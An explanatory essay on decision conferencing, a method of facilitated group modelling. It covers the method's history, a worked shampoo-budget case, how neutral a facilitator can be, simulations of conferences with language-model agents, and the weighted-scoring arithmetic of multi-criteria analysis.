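# Decision conferencing: how facilitated group modelling seeks commitment, and what is known about its results

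## What a decision conference is and where it came from

A decision conference is a working meeting, usually two days long, in which the people who must make a decision and live with its consequences build a model of that decision together. An impartial outside facilitator runs the meeting. The model is a computer file that holds the options, the aims they should serve and the group's figures and judgements about them, and the group revises it during the discussion. Businesses, ministries, local councils and armed forces have used the method, most often to plan strategy or divide a budget. Phillips and Bana e Costa (2007), in *Transparent prioritisation, budgeting and resource allocation with multi-criteria decision analysis*, mention thousands of decision conferences in more than 15 countries.

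Lawrence Phillips, a decision analyst at the London School of Economics (LSE), is the method's main theorist. His *Decision Conferencing* (2007) looks back over some 25 years of practice. Facilitators run their meetings in different ways, but Rouwette and Franco (2024), in *Engaged Decision Making*, report the four elements that seemed central to Phillips: key players attend, the facilitator is impartial, the group builds the model during the meeting and watches it develop on a screen, and the process is interactive and iterative.

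Key players are the people whose views, knowledge or authority the decision needs. The organisers pick them so that every main perspective on the issue is represented. Phillips and Bana e Costa openly state the assumption behind this approach, which is that the people who own the problem, with their advisers, already have all the data and judgement needed to resolve it. This is a strong assumption, because a conference can only draw out what its participants already know.

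The facilitator guides how the group works but contributes nothing to the content. Rouwette and Franco find an early example in a 1772 letter by Benjamin Franklin, who had been consulted about a change of job. He explained a way to decide rather than saying which job to take. His method was to list the arguments for and against, then strike out those that balance each other until one side runs out. Not all practitioners accept such a strict division between process and content. At Curtin University in Australia, where Phillips trained staff in 1989, Klass and Schmidenberg argued that a facilitator who helps a group with strategy has to know something about strategic management.

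The two remaining elements, building the model in front of the group and revising it through discussion, are linked. Because participants see the model on a screen from its first line, they are less likely to distrust it as a black box. When someone makes a point, the facilitator asks what it means and where it fits, and the group enters it. The new result gives people something to question, and they then change the model or change their minds. The model is an aid to thinking and need only be good enough to settle the issue at hand, which Phillips calls "requisite".

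### Why able people decide badly together

Organisations give hard decisions to groups because several people know more than one, and because those who take part in a decision tend to understand it better and accept it more readily. Chun (1992), in the LSE doctoral thesis *The Effectiveness of a Facilitated Group Decision Support System (Decision Conferencing)*, sets these gains against many failings that researchers have found in committees. Junior members defer to senior ones, and one or two people dominate. Groups reach for a solution before they have looked properly at the problem, or follow a single train of thought for too long. Members of a close-knit team may keep their doubts to themselves to preserve harmony, a pattern that the psychologist Irving Janis named groupthink. And because nobody feels individually responsible for the group's decision, people may work less hard and agree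 to something more extreme than they would alone.

Wood (2004), in *A study of the perception of the impact of modeling*, a Curtin thesis on decision conferencing, adds that groups often fail to use key information that their own members hold. If so, putting the right people in a room does not ensure that the group will use what they know.

Expertise does not prevent such failures either. Rouwette and Franco open their book with the Everest disaster of May 1996, when two of the world's most experienced high-altitude climbers, each leading a commercial party, ignored their own rule that anyone who had not reached the summit by 2 p.m. must turn back. Five people died, including both leaders. The case illustrates how people can break a sound rule even when they know exactly why they made it, though a diagnosis of overconfidence made after the event proves little about boardrooms.

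Phillips and Bana e Costa observe that when each department makes the best budget choice for itself, the choices seldom add up to the best use of the whole budget. They also describe how, after the meeting, people who lost the argument can form small teams and carry on in secret with projects that nobody approved. An organisation can therefore make a sensible decision and still fail to carry it out. This is why advocates of decision conferencing care so much about commitment, meaning the willingness to act on the agreed way forward.

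### Decision analysis and group decision support

The technical half of the method comes from decision analysis, the applied form of decision theory. An analyst breaks a decision into parts that people can judge one at a time, then combines the judgements arithmetically. Phillips (2025), in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, names three key ingredients: how much people value each consequence, how much of one aim they would give up for another, and how probable they think uncertain events are. When uncertainty is the main difficulty, analysts usually draw a decision tree, which branches first into the available actions and then into the events that might follow. Suppose a product launch has a 60 per cent chance of earning £10 million and a 40 per cent chance of losing £5 million. Its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5, or £4 million, and the analyst compares this with the expected values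 of the alternatives.

In many decisions the harder part is that the aims conflict. A group choosing a building site, to take an example from LSE's *Revolutionising decision-making in complex multi-stakeholder contexts*, will disagree about how much cost, location, ease of use and environmental compatibility should count. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) deals with this by scoring every option on every criterion, giving each criterion a weight and adding up the weighted scores. Rouwette and Franco work through a small case in which option A scores 2.05 on the first criterion and 0.97 on the second, while option B scores 1.45 and 2.30. With weights of 0.40 and 0.60, the totals are:

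- A: 0.40 × 2.05 + 0.60 × 0.97 = 1.40
- B: 0.40 × 1.45 + 0.60 × 2.30 = 1.96 (the book's table has 2.96, a misprint)

B comes out ahead and stays ahead until the weight on the first criterion passes about 0.69. Changing an input to see whether the answer changes is called sensitivity analysis, and it can also help a group get past a disagreement. Two managers arguing over whether that weight should be 0.40 or 0.55 can see that B wins either way and drop the matter without either giving in.

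Adding a meeting and a computer to this produces one kind of group decision support system (GDSS), a general name for any combination of computing and procedure meant to help a group decide. In 1987, DeSanctis and Gallupe sorted these systems into levels, in a scheme that Wood adopts. Systems at the lowest level help members exchange information. Those at the middle level add models and decision techniques. At the top level, the computer regulates who communicates with whom and may provide expert advice. Wood puts decision conferencing at the middle level, but notes that it would rank at the top in a later classification by Watson, which is based on what the group produces.

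### From Westinghouse to London and Albany

In May 1979 the managing director of the Westinghouse Elevator Company came to a meeting at Decisions and Designs Inc. (DDI), a Washington consulting firm with more than two dozen decision analysts who held doctorates. Cameron Peterson, DDI's technical director, expected a handful of senior people, but the managing director brought his whole management team, about 20 in all. Peterson adapted his plan to the larger group, and the consultants were surprised that everyone agreed on the result by the end.

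The details of this story are uncertain because the accounts differ. Phillips and Bana e Costa describe two days spent on designs for a new factory, while Phillips's 2025 account describes three days spent on a new type of elevator. Both accounts agree on the size of the group and on the surprise. Phillips and Bana e Costa add that a later follow-up attributed the successful implementation largely to the participants' support for the results, but they do not explain who did the follow-up or how.

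Peterson changed who took part in the analysis. He had been expecting a few senior people, but the entire team now worked on the model. DDI's report writers also worked through the evenings, so each manager went home with a written account of what the group had agreed.

According to Wood, Phillips's Decision Analysis Unit at the LSE took up the idea in 1981. In his earlier consulting, Phillips had interviewed managers separately and drawn the decision tree himself. Working with the key players in one room led him to see the analyst as someone who helps the group. He also provided an explanation, missing until then, of why the American meeting had worked. It combined the idea of the requisite model with the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein's principles for consultants, which Phillips applied to facilitation. The LSE also owned two programs that let a facilitator build this sort of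 model live, Hiview for comparing options and Equity for allocating resources. The LSE's web page credits the school's research with producing decision conferencing, but Phillips more fairly credits Peterson with the first conference.

International Computers Ltd. (ICL), then Britain's largest computer company, became a client. Its managing director, Robb Wilmot, wanted to know how to spend £200 million on alternatives to the mainframe, and Phillips facilitated a conference to help him decide. From 1984 ICL and the LSE developed the method jointly. ICL later ran conferences with its own facilitators, including Peter Hall, whose meetings Chun surveyed along with those of Peterson and Phillips. By the time of Wood's research, ICL was selling the service to British local authorities. Its main contribution was to turn a specialism of a few analysts into a commercial service.

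John Rohrbaugh's group at the State University of New York at Albany came to decision conferencing from the study of judgement. Rohrbaugh had worked on social judgement analysis, which assumes that people often disagree because they unknowingly give the same information different weights. A computer infers each person's weights from a series of judgements and shows them to the group, so that members can discuss their reasons as well as their conclusions. In experiments that Chun reviews, Rohrbaugh compared this technique with two established ways of polling a group. All three gave equally good judgements, but social judgement analysis brought members closer to agreement. The Albany view of the decision conference follows from this work. *Decision Conferencing A Unique Approach to the Behavioral Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (1992), a chapter by Patricia Reagan-Cirincione and Rohrbaugh,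 treats the conference as a way to combine several experts' judgements.

The two schools also describe the goal differently. Schuman and Rohrbaugh wrote that decision conferences are for groups that need to reach consensus. In the tradition that runs from the LSE to Curtin, the goal is shared understanding, in which participants understand the issue and one another's positions but may still disagree about parts of it. This difference matters for any test of the method, because a group that doesn't reach the consensus sought by the Albany school can still reach shared understanding.

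### What it is not

When an expert writes a report for a client, both the thinking and the model stay with the expert. Schein distinguished consultants who sell information, consultants who diagnose a problem and prescribe a cure as a doctor would, and process consultants, who help clients solve the problem themselves. Phillips illustrates the difference with a British organisation that was considering a new factory in the 1980s. Its first consultants interviewed key people, built a model on their own and presented what they considered the best course. The company felt they had missed the underlying problem and asked Phillips for a decision conference. The group built a new model, preferred refurbishing an existing factory and soon did so. The comparison is imperfect because Phillips ran the second exercise himself and, as he acknowledges, the participants still remembered the information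 that the first consultants had gathered.

A Delphi survey, which the RAND Corporation developed for forecasting technological change, does without a meeting. A coordinator sends a questionnaire to a panel, summarises the anonymous answers, sends the summary back with a second questionnaire, and repeats this until opinions converge. This prevents anyone from dominating and removes the need to defer to a superior, but panel members can't ask each other what they meant. Decision conference facilitators, by contrast, encourage debate and look for differences of opinion, relying on the model and their own skill to keep the argument useful.

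In the electronic meeting rooms that spread from the 1980s, each participant types ideas, comments or votes at a keyboard into a shared system. Phillips (1991), in *Decision conferencing*, called his own method "decidedly people-centred" by contrast, because participants have no direct access to computers and talk to each other as in any other meeting. Colin Eden, whose comparison Wood cites, saw electronic meeting systems mostly as a way to make meetings more productive by handling data better, whereas decision conferencing aims at a decision and at commitment to act on it.

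### One conference or many

Some problems take more than one two-day meeting. Phillips uses "decision conference" only for a single meeting and "decision conferencing" for sustained work with one client, although the second term is also the name of the whole method. Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management, for example, used the longer form. It had commissioned a national survey of opinion in 2004 and did not know what to do with the very wide range of views it received. Through many conferences in 2005, its members turned the findings into 26 criteria. In separate workshops, outside experts scored six ways of storing the waste and three ways of burying it deep underground.

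Wood believed that practice was moving in this direction, with more preparation and more follow-up. She could not be sure, because the consultants who run most conferences rarely publish and their international forum admits members by invitation only. The published descriptions may therefore lag behind what facilitators do, and a finding about a single two-day meeting may not hold for a year of work with the same client.

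### The claim

The Westinghouse story already contains, in miniature, the argument that advocates have made ever since. It runs as a chain:

1. People who build and explore a model together come to a shared understanding of the issue.
2. Out of that understanding grow a sense of common purpose and a commitment to the way forward.
3. People who are committed carry out what the group agreed.

Phillips and Bana e Costa make the strongest claim, that engaging the key players in the modelling ensures their ownership of the model and the implementation that follows. By 2025 Phillips was claiming only "a degree of commitment to the way forward". Wood reviewed the literature in 2004 and found that writers repeated the first two steps in successive papers, often from the same early diagrams by Phillips, and that none of them had directly tested whether the modelling produced either the understanding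 or the commitment.

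## How the two days run, and why people and model are treated as one system

### From the coal face to the meeting room

Phillips calls decision conferencing socio-technical, a term that comes from research in coal mines. Mechanised longwall working, in which men and machines work along one long coal face, broke up the small groups in British pits that had organised their own work on shorter faces. In *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, Trist and Bamforth (1951) argued that safety and output had both depended on those groups. Eric Trist, of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, described the industry's puzzle in a passage reproduced in Quotewise's *Eric Trist*: productivity was low despite better equipment, and men were leaving the pits despite higher wages and better amenities.

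Buteau's *Lessons from Eric Trist* summarises Trist's account of the Haighmoor seam in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). Miners and managers there chose to work in more autonomous groups instead of extending the conventional pattern of small, closely supervised tasks, and nobody proposed going back to the old tools. Trist took from this the aim of a "best match" between the needs of the social and technical systems. Tavistock researchers later compared mining methods at different levels of mechanisation in north-west Durham, treating each production unit as one socio-technical system. Fitting the social and technical sides to each other meant designing the work group and the machinery together. The same machinery allows more than one way of organising people, and some ways work better than others.

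Phillips applied this to computers in meetings. In a 1988 paper reprinted in Humphreys and Wisudha's *Techniques and Tools Providing Strategic Decision Support* (1990), he counts the participants, facilitator, analyst, computer and software as a single system. On this view, a more elaborate model can make a meeting worse, because managers who cannot follow it have to defer to the analyst. In 2025 Phillips justified the label by pointing out that a technical model serves social purposes. The mining studies support him only by analogy. They make it plausible that the fit between people and technology matters, but studies of decision conferences would have to show whether this particular model fits this kind of meeting.

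### When a group avoids its task

The Tavistock tradition also offered an explanation of why a group with a clear task may avoid doing it. It came from the psychoanalyst Wilfred Bion, whose *Experiences in Groups* (1961) appears among the references of Phillips's 2007 chapter. Williams, in *The work group*, sets out Bion's main distinction. A work group consciously shares a task, as a committee does when it works through an agenda. The same people may also behave as if they had met for some other purpose, of which they need not be aware. Bion called these hidden purposes basic assumptions and described three of them:

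- **Dependency:** members act as if an all-knowing leader will keep them safe.
- **Fight-flight:** they act as if they had to attack or escape a threat.
- **Pairing:** they wait for two of their number to come up with the solution.

Phillips and Phillips (1993), in *Facilitated work groups*, apply this way of thinking to meetings about real decisions. They assume that every group has an emotional life, and that each participant feels a tension between what is best for the group and what he or she wants. The facilitator notices what people say and do, how they relate to each other and what he or she is feeling, and intervenes only to keep the group working on its task.

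Phillips gives an example of a fight among the leaders of several drug development teams, who had met to divide a limited budget. Each defended their own project. Several conversations were going at once, and two people stood on opposite sides of a table shaking their fingers at each other. Phillips asked everyone to sit down and stop talking. He called choosing a portfolio of drugs Task A, and told them to leave it for Task B, which was to consider how well they were doing on Task A. After a silence someone said, "Not very well." The group discussed its own behaviour for 10 or 15 minutes. Phillips sent them back to Task A without commenting on what they had said, and this time they worked constructively.

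People competing for one budget have an obvious reason to argue, so Bion's theory is not needed to explain the quarrel. The theory is also hard to test, because observers have to infer a basic assumption from behaviour and can seldom show that a group did not have one. Bion's work has never become established in mainstream social science. The practical advice does not depend on the theory, since a pause in which people look at their own progress may help a quarrelling group whatever the cause.

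In Phillips's account, the model also helps manage anxiety. He draws on Harold Bridger, who held that to change, people need time and space to meet and some "cover" under which they can safely explore a new relationship with the outside world. In a decision conference, the facilitator and the model provide the cover. Participants can enter a drastic cut into the model and see the consequences without proposing it. Phillips calls a model used in this way a transitional object, which the group may discard once it knows what to do.

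### Before the meeting

The facilitator first meets the client, the person accountable for the decision, to find out what the problem is and whether a decision conference would help. If so, they set the objectives, choose the key players and agree what preparation to ask of them. The client then sends each participant a calling note, a letter or email giving the meeting's purpose, practical arrangements and likely stages, along with information to think about beforehand. Heller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Common Ground*, summarise Phillips's procedure and add that the note asks people to commit to attending without interruption. Anyone who leaves for an hour will miss the reasons for what the others put into the model meanwhile.

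Phillips's 1988 paper describes one conference from beginning to end. The managing director of a company that made and sold a leading women's shampoo had heard from head office that he was spending far more on advertising than any other company selling it abroad. He believed that special circumstances in his country justified the spending, most of which went on television. He had no time to test how a cut in one region would affect sales, so he called a decision conference. He brought his marketing, distribution and production managers, several supporting staff and representatives of the company's two advertising agencies. The agencies had knowledge the others lacked, but they stood to lose business if the group decided on a cut.

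The number of participants varies. The 22 conferences in Chun's survey had between 4 and 30 people, with an average of 12. Peterson's groups averaged almost 18 and Phillips's between 9 and 10.

The LSE built a room for these meetings, called the Pod. Participants sat at a round table in an octagonal room, with whiteboards on the walls and two screens for slides, drawings, video and computer output. The only visible information technology was a hand-held remote control. Phillips wanted a room that would not put off people who disliked computers. He thought the Pod differed from electronic meeting rooms, such as those at Xerox and the University of Arizona, because their designers saw communication as a group's main activity. In his view, a group's real work was to weigh uncertainty, form preferences and make judgements.

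Two outsiders usually run the meeting. The facilitator leads the discussion and draws the model on the whiteboards, while a decision analyst enters it into the computer. Because the analyst handles the typing and calculation, the facilitator can focus on the people.

Some organisers prepare much more than a calling note. *Multiple criteria decision analysis in the context of health technology assessment* (Angelis, Montibeller and colleagues, 2017) describes a one-day conference held at the LSE on 30 April 2015 about three drug treatments for advanced bowel cancer. The researchers reviewed the literature and built a model with 18 criteria before the 13 participants arrived. The participants, who had received background material a week earlier, went through the model one cluster of criteria at a time and revised it as they talked. The final version had nine criteria. Cetuximab scored 45.7 out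 of 100, panitumumab 42.3, and aflibercept plus chemotherapy 14.4. This preparation made it possible to finish in a day, but it also meant that the researchers had framed the problem before the discussion began. Because the exercise was a simulation, the participants had no decision to carry out afterwards.

### Airing the issues

The conference opens with the objectives, which participants may question and change. They then discuss the issues as they see them, without formal presentations, while the facilitator tries to work out what sort of problem they have. They may need to compare rival plans, set priorities within a budget or reconsider the whole direction of the organisation. Humphreys and Wisudha note that participants too often argue about tactics without ever having agreed on the mission, the objectives or the strategy.

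The facilitator also has to decide whether the group should explore many issues or a few in depth. Groups under threat may need help to think more broadly. Chun examined 12 conferences that had the same organisation, software and facilitator. Groups facing a threat, such as falling profits or a shrinking market share, came up with fewer options and criteria than groups with more opportunities than they could afford. The LSE team suggested asking threatened groups to imagine several different futures. It offered this as a working hypothesis because its conferences did not come from a representative set of organisations.

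In the shampoo conference the facilitator asked what the group would do with the money if it did cut television advertising. Until then the participants had thought only about the size of the advertising budget, and they had meant to use the conference to justify it. They now found five alternatives to carrying on as before:

- change the product into a family shampoo that men and children would use too
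- hand out free samples widely
- develop other hair products to go with it
- launch a prestigious high-quality product
- improve distribution of the existing shampoo

Phillips generalises from this to what he calls the single-option fallacy. People often list the pros and cons of one proposal and reject it if the cons are heavier, which means they accept the alternative without examining it, even though it may be worse. The managers had been making the same mistake in reverse when they defended the advertising without asking what else the money could buy.

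### Building a model and doubting it

Once the facilitator has a view of the problem, he chooses a general form for the model and the group supplies the content. Phillips claims that one benefit of this stage is a common vocabulary. Research in his unit found that senior executives, even within one company, usually did not share an understanding of words such as "goal", "strategy" and "risk". To put a goal into the model, they have to agree on what the word means.

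For the shampoo company, the facilitator turned the arguments for and against the six options into a tree of criteria. The main benefit branches were growth, market leadership, profitability and flexibility, and costs had a separate branch. The group then judged how well each option did on each criterion and how much the criteria mattered. When participants could not agree on a score, they marked it with a red asterisk, moved on, and tried other values later.

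The computer combined these judgements and plotted the benefits of each option against its costs. New products and the high-quality shampoo did badly. Better distribution looked cheaper and more beneficial than carrying on as before.

Groups rarely accept the first results. The facilitator encourages people to say when a result makes them uneasy, and Phillips regards the gap between the model's results and people's intuition as what drives the discussion. The group may have left out something important or misjudged a score, and it then changes the model. It is also possible that someone's intuition rested on a single aspect of the problem, which gives that person a reason to think again.

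The shampoo group argued about costs. The family shampoo ranked first when costs carried half the total weight, but better distribution ranked first when they carried less than 30 per cent. Several participants thought costs fairly unimportant and liked the distribution option. Further changes left no clear winner, as three options looked reasonable: the status quo with its heavy advertising, more promotion, and better distribution. But the participants had begun to see their problem differently. They had arrived intending to defend the advertising budget, and now wanted to know how to divide the available money between advertising, promotion and distribution.

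### A second model and a plan

The group could not answer that question with the first model, so it spent the next morning building another. The managers for distribution, promotion and advertising each explained what they were doing and what they would do with more money or less. This gave four possible levels of distribution, three of promotion and five of advertising, or 60 combinations, though some made little sense. The company had figures for the cost of its current activities, and the group estimated the other costs. It then judged how much each level would contribute to growth, leadership and profit.

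The table gives the costs of the existing plan and of the plan the group came to prefer. Phillips does not state the unit.

| Activity | Existing plan | Cost | Preferred plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | 60 per cent of the country | 9.5 | The same area, quicker and better | 11.5 |
| Promotion | Samples and price cuts | 1.5 | Heavy sampling | 3.0 |
| Advertising | 80 per cent of the country | 11.1 | Less frequent | 8.5 |
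| Total | | 22.1 | | 23.0 |

For roughly the existing cost, the most beneficial combination in the model had better distribution, no promotion and the same advertising as before. On those figures, advertising had not been the problem. The participants agreed that their promotion campaign was feeble and that they should either drop it or do it properly. Rather than adopt the model's combination, they chose to do the promotion properly and to cut advertising to satisfy head office. Phillips acknowledges that they liked this plan partly for reasons that were not in the model.

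A conference ends with a list of actions, so that people can start on them when they return to work. The shampoo group told the two agencies to cut their budgets by 10 per cent and propose how to do it. It doubled the promotion manager's budget and gave him two weeks to submit a new campaign. It also asked the distribution manager for a new plan. Phillips reports that the company had put all the strategies into effect within the month.

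This is a practitioner's account of a success. Phillips does not name the company or give its later sales, so the case shows how a conference can change the question a group is asking, but not whether the new answer was good. He also does not explain a mismatch in the figures. The preferred plan cuts advertising by almost a quarter, from 11.1 to 8.5, whereas the agencies had to find only 10 per cent.

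### What the facilitator does

The facilitator works as a process consultant in Schein's sense. In Phillips's account, he mostly asks open questions and listens early on. Once he understands the situation better, he can offer an idea as a question beginning "I wonder if", which is easy for the client to turn down. He asks questions beginning "Have you thought about" later still. Phillips warns that a suggestion made too early adds to the content and can leave the group dependent on the facilitator.

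Much of the facilitator's work is routine. He keeps track of time and tells the group "We're on track" or "We need to speed up", without praise or blame. He asks for evidence and other points of view, and he checks that people mean the same thing by the same word. In healthcare, some people use "risk" for the probability of harm, while others include how serious the harm would be. When someone takes a position, he repeats it in his own words and asks whether he has understood. He summarises often, which keeps everyone at the same point in the discussion and later helps him write the report.

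When a discussion drifts, the facilitator may say he is unclear how a remark bears on the task, and then restate the task. If somebody objects that the group has already dismissed an issue, the facilitator can ask whether people are no longer allowed to discuss it when it comes up again. Phillips calls this handing a statement back in changed form. The model also hands back participants' numbers in changed form, by combining their separate judgements into a result they can examine.

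Sometimes the facilitator confronts the group. At one conference the marketing staff praised a new product and the accountants said it would cost too much to develop. The facilitator challenged them to find a way to have the product at a lower development cost. After revising the model many times, they agreed on a new option, in which an outside organisation would share the costs and the profits.

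Phillips says facilitators should never interpret the behaviour of a participant or of the group. Although the method draws on Bion, a decision conference is not group therapy, and people who have come to discuss a budget will resent being diagnosed. One facilitator Phillips trained struggled through a role-playing session and returned the next day blaming the group for being uncooperative. He tried to redirect the participants, they resisted, and he became angrier. Phillips suggested that he ask them how to move forward, and within minutes they were working well together. The trainee later said he had not realised how important it was to stay impartial whatever he felt.

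A facilitator who does not know what to do next can admit it to the group, or call a five-minute break and talk to the group's leader. Phillips has also hired another consultant to help him see what he was getting wrong with a client.

Other facilitators work differently. Chun reports how five of them divided 100 points among the phases of a decision, based on how important they considered each phase. One of the five, Stuart Wooler, worked in Phillips's unit at the LSE.

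| Phase | Hall | Peterson | Phillips | Rohrbaugh | Wooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the problem | 20 | 30 | 25 | 35 | 20 |
| Generating options and criteria | 20 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Evaluation | 20 | 5 | 35 | 30 | 45 |
| Implementation | 40 | 50 | 25 | 15 | 20 |

Peterson gave implementation half the points and evaluation only 5, while Wooler gave evaluation 45. Rohrbaugh's 15 for implementation fits the Albany interest in combining judgements, though one man's answer is not enough to show what a whole school believed. The five men were giving opinions about importance, and Chun did not time the phases or observe how they divided their meetings. He adds that some facilitators imposed a fixed sequence of activities and kept as much control as possible, while others let the group decide how to proceed. A study of "decision conferencing" may therefore cover meetings that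 differ considerably.

### How far the facilitator is neutral

Phillips and Phillips hold that the facilitator contributes mainly to process and structure and leaves the content to the group. The shampoo conference shows how hard it is to keep process and structure separate from content. The question about how else the money could be used added no facts about shampoo, but it changed the subject of the meeting. The managing director had come to defend his budget, and because of that question he left with a smaller advertising budget.

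The form of the model also affects what a group can conclude. The facilitator chooses that form and, Chun notes, the software. The first shampoo model compared six separate strategies, so it could not have produced the mixture that the group finally adopted. Control of the timetable matters too, because a facilitator who says that time is short is also deciding which disagreement the group will stop discussing.

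Research from Phillips's own unit suggests how strong such effects can be. In a study that Humphreys and Wisudha summarise, an interviewer talked to people who lived near a hazardous waste incinerator and opened each interview in one of four ways:

- A vague invitation to give their views on hazardous waste led people to explore only a few issues, and those not very far.
- A fully structured problem, with options, criteria and evaluations supplied, had the same effect.
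- A scenario that named several aspects of the subject and three methods of disposal led them to explore more widely.
- A request to think about options and criteria, without saying which, led them to explore in more depth.

The report concluded that an interviewer cannot be independent and impartial, because nobody can ask about a problem without framing it. The interviews were with individuals, and a group of senior managers can more easily object to a question. Even so, a facilitator who asks for options and criteria is asking something much like the fourth opening, and may be steering the group towards depth without meaning to.

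Phillips describes a case in which he steered a group without meaning to. Experts were comparing agents that enhance magnetic resonance scans. They agreed about the data but not about how much weight to give each of eight criteria, because the weights depended on the patient's age and condition. Phillips asked them to think of a typical patient. They invented one and agreed on the weights, but then began to doubt that the model would apply to their own patients. Phillips eventually realised that he had brought the idea of an "average patient" from his work for drug regulators, who approve medicines for whole populations, whereas radiologists make decisions about one person at a time. The group then described eight types of patient and agreed on a separate set of weights for each.

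A defender of the method can point out that the experts caught the mistake. They could see what the model assumed and were free to reject it. The shampoo group likewise replaced its entire model after one day. An ordinary meeting also has a frame, usually set by the chair, who often cares which option wins. On this view, a facilitator is impartial if they have no stake in the result and no power to decide it.

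This is a good reply, but it depends on participants noticing the frame. The imaging experts noticed because they knew how much patients differ. Nobody is likely to question a frame that matches what everyone in the room already believes, and the client who commissions the conference helps choose who is in the room. Facilitators can fairly claim to be impartial between the options, but they still influence the outcome. Phillips does not claim otherwise, and one of the principles he takes from Schein is that everything a facilitator does is an intervention, including saying nothing.

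### Remote and simulated conferences

Some of the work can be done at a distance. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, staff of the European Medicines Agency held a decision conference on how soon to approve vaccines that had not completed their trials. A few of them refined the model afterwards, and Phillips mentions briefly that an expert from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control helped to improve some of the figures in a one-hour telephone meeting. Running a whole conference remotely would be harder than checking figures with one expert, because facilitators rely on watching how people behave towards each other, and they can see much less of that on a video call than in person.

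Heller and colleagues replaced the participants with large language models. In their simulation, a moderator agent introduces a topic, two participant agents each respond, and a judge agent decides whether they agree. The debate continues until the judge finds agreement, and the moderator then moves on to the next stage. The stages are discussing the issues, building a model and exploring the results. Another agent rates the quality of the debate. The topics came from a real decision conference on drug policy, whose participants had developed criteria for judging policies, defined different ways of regulating drugs and applied their model to alcohol.

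The researchers also tested how well six language models recognise what position a text takes, which is the judge's main skill. One test used 676 short passages from online debates, which people had labelled as for, against or neutral. The best model, Llama 3 70B, classified 66.7 per cent correctly, GPT-4 60.6 per cent, and the weakest, Gemma 7B, 43 per cent. Heller and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language models can reliably detect agreement even in nuanced debates. They also report that the simulation with a judge agent reached outcomes comparable to those of the real conference.

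An error rate of one in three hardly justifies the word "reliably", although these passages came with little context and a judge agent has a whole debate to go on. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and far stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores are weak evidence of what is possible now. Even with better models, the simulation would still move on when its participants agree, whereas in Phillips's method people may reach a shared understanding and still disagree about parts of the issue. The simulated participants also have no budgets to lose or jobs to return to, so the simulation can test whether a debate arrives at sensible criteria but not whether taking part makes people willing to act.

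Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, have a single language model play all the members of a panel. They applied the method to Germany's energy transition up to 2050. In the first workshop the model speaks for five experts, in fields from regulation to public behaviour. Its instructions are to argue, avoid agreeing too quickly and record dissent before settling on one answer for each item. In a later workshop a simulated panel of stakeholders uses multi-criteria decision analysis to choose between possible futures. The transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words, let anyone check how the panel reached a particular score, which is rarely possible with a human workshop.

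Ross and Ross present the approach as cheaper and easier to repeat than assembling real experts, and they call their application a proof of concept. Five experts simulated by one model may well share the same blind spots, even when they argue with each other. The person who writes the instructions also frames the problem, much as a facilitator does, and simulated experts have no patients or customers to make them doubt that framing. A human facilitator or expert can step in at any stage. An organiser could use the approach to rehearse a conference and look for missing options before the key players meet.

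## How the group's model turns judgements into priorities

Whether real people or simulated ones supply the judgements, the arithmetic that combines them is the weighted addition of multi-criteria decision analysis. For option i, it gives an overall value of

V(i) = Σⱼ w(j) × v(i, j)

Here v(i, j) is the score of option i on criterion j, w(j) is the weight of that criterion, and Σⱼ means "add up over all the criteria". The weights normally sum to 1, so if every score lies between 0 and 100, the total does too.

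In this additive model, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. A site with poor transport may still rank first because it is cheap to run. If nobody would accept an option that falls below a certain level on one criterion, however well it does on the others, the group should remove such options before scoring the rest.

### When it is legitimate to add

Adding scores makes sense only if people's preferences on one criterion do not depend on how an option performs on another. Someone renting a flat may care a lot about a parking space if the flat is miles from a station, but hardly at all if the station is next door, so no single score for parking would suit every flat.

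*An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), from the British civil service's Government Analysis Function, calls the strict condition mutual preferential independence, meaning that the rate at which people would trade any two criteria against each other must not depend on the level of a third. If a participant hesitates to give a score because "it depends" on something else, the condition may not hold. The usual remedy is to redefine the criteria, for example by combining parking and distance from the station into one criterion, ease of getting to work.

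Criteria can be correlated and still meet this condition. Larger flats cost more to heat, but a tenant can still judge the value of an extra room separately from the value of a lower bill.

Gansen, Klinger and Rogowski (2019), in *MCDA-based deliberation to value health states*, describe a meeting where the participants never agreed on weights. In Bremen, 34 students spent a day trying to value states of health described on six dimensions, such as pain, vitality and mental health. Small groups agreed on scores for each dimension. All the students then had to compare the dimensions by imagining one of them improving from worst to best while the others stayed at their worst. Some objected that this could hardly happen, because the dimensions all affect one another. Others refused to trade one dimension against another when the result might lead to somebody being denied care.

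The first objection is partly about facts rather than preferences, though Gansen and colleagues think it casts doubt on the additive form. Redefining the criteria would not have answered the second objection. The meeting was much larger than most decision conferences, and the students had no decision of their own to make, so the meeting is a poor guide to how often groups refuse to weight criteria.

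### Scores from 0 to 100

On each criterion, the worst option usually gets 0 and the best gets 100, and the group places the others in between. If a criterion has a natural measure, a curve can convert it into scores. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual from 2009, gives the example of options that would create between 200 and 1,000 jobs. If each extra job is worth as much as the last, 600 jobs score 50. Later gains are often worth less. In the Government Analysis Function's example of a crisis response service, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. To draw such a curve, the facilitator asks which level lies halfway in value between the worst and the best, then divides each half in the same way.

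Where there is no natural measure, people judge the scores directly. This is quicker, but it combines the question of how well an option will perform with the question of how much the group would value that performance. The Government Analysis Function wants subject experts to answer the first question and the decision makers to answer the second. The experts may also have a stake in the answer, as the advertising agencies did at the shampoo conference.

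Zero on the scale is a convention, as it is on a Celsius thermometer, so an option that scores 80 is not five times as good as one that scores 16. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. A facilitator can therefore check the scores by asking whether a gap of 20 points is worth half as much as a gap of 40.

### Why "how important is it?" is the wrong question

*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the British Treasury's Green Book on appraising public spending, uses the example of a family car to show why weights should not rest on importance alone. Most buyers would call safety very important, but if all the cars they are considering are about equally safe, safety does little to help them choose and should carry little weight.

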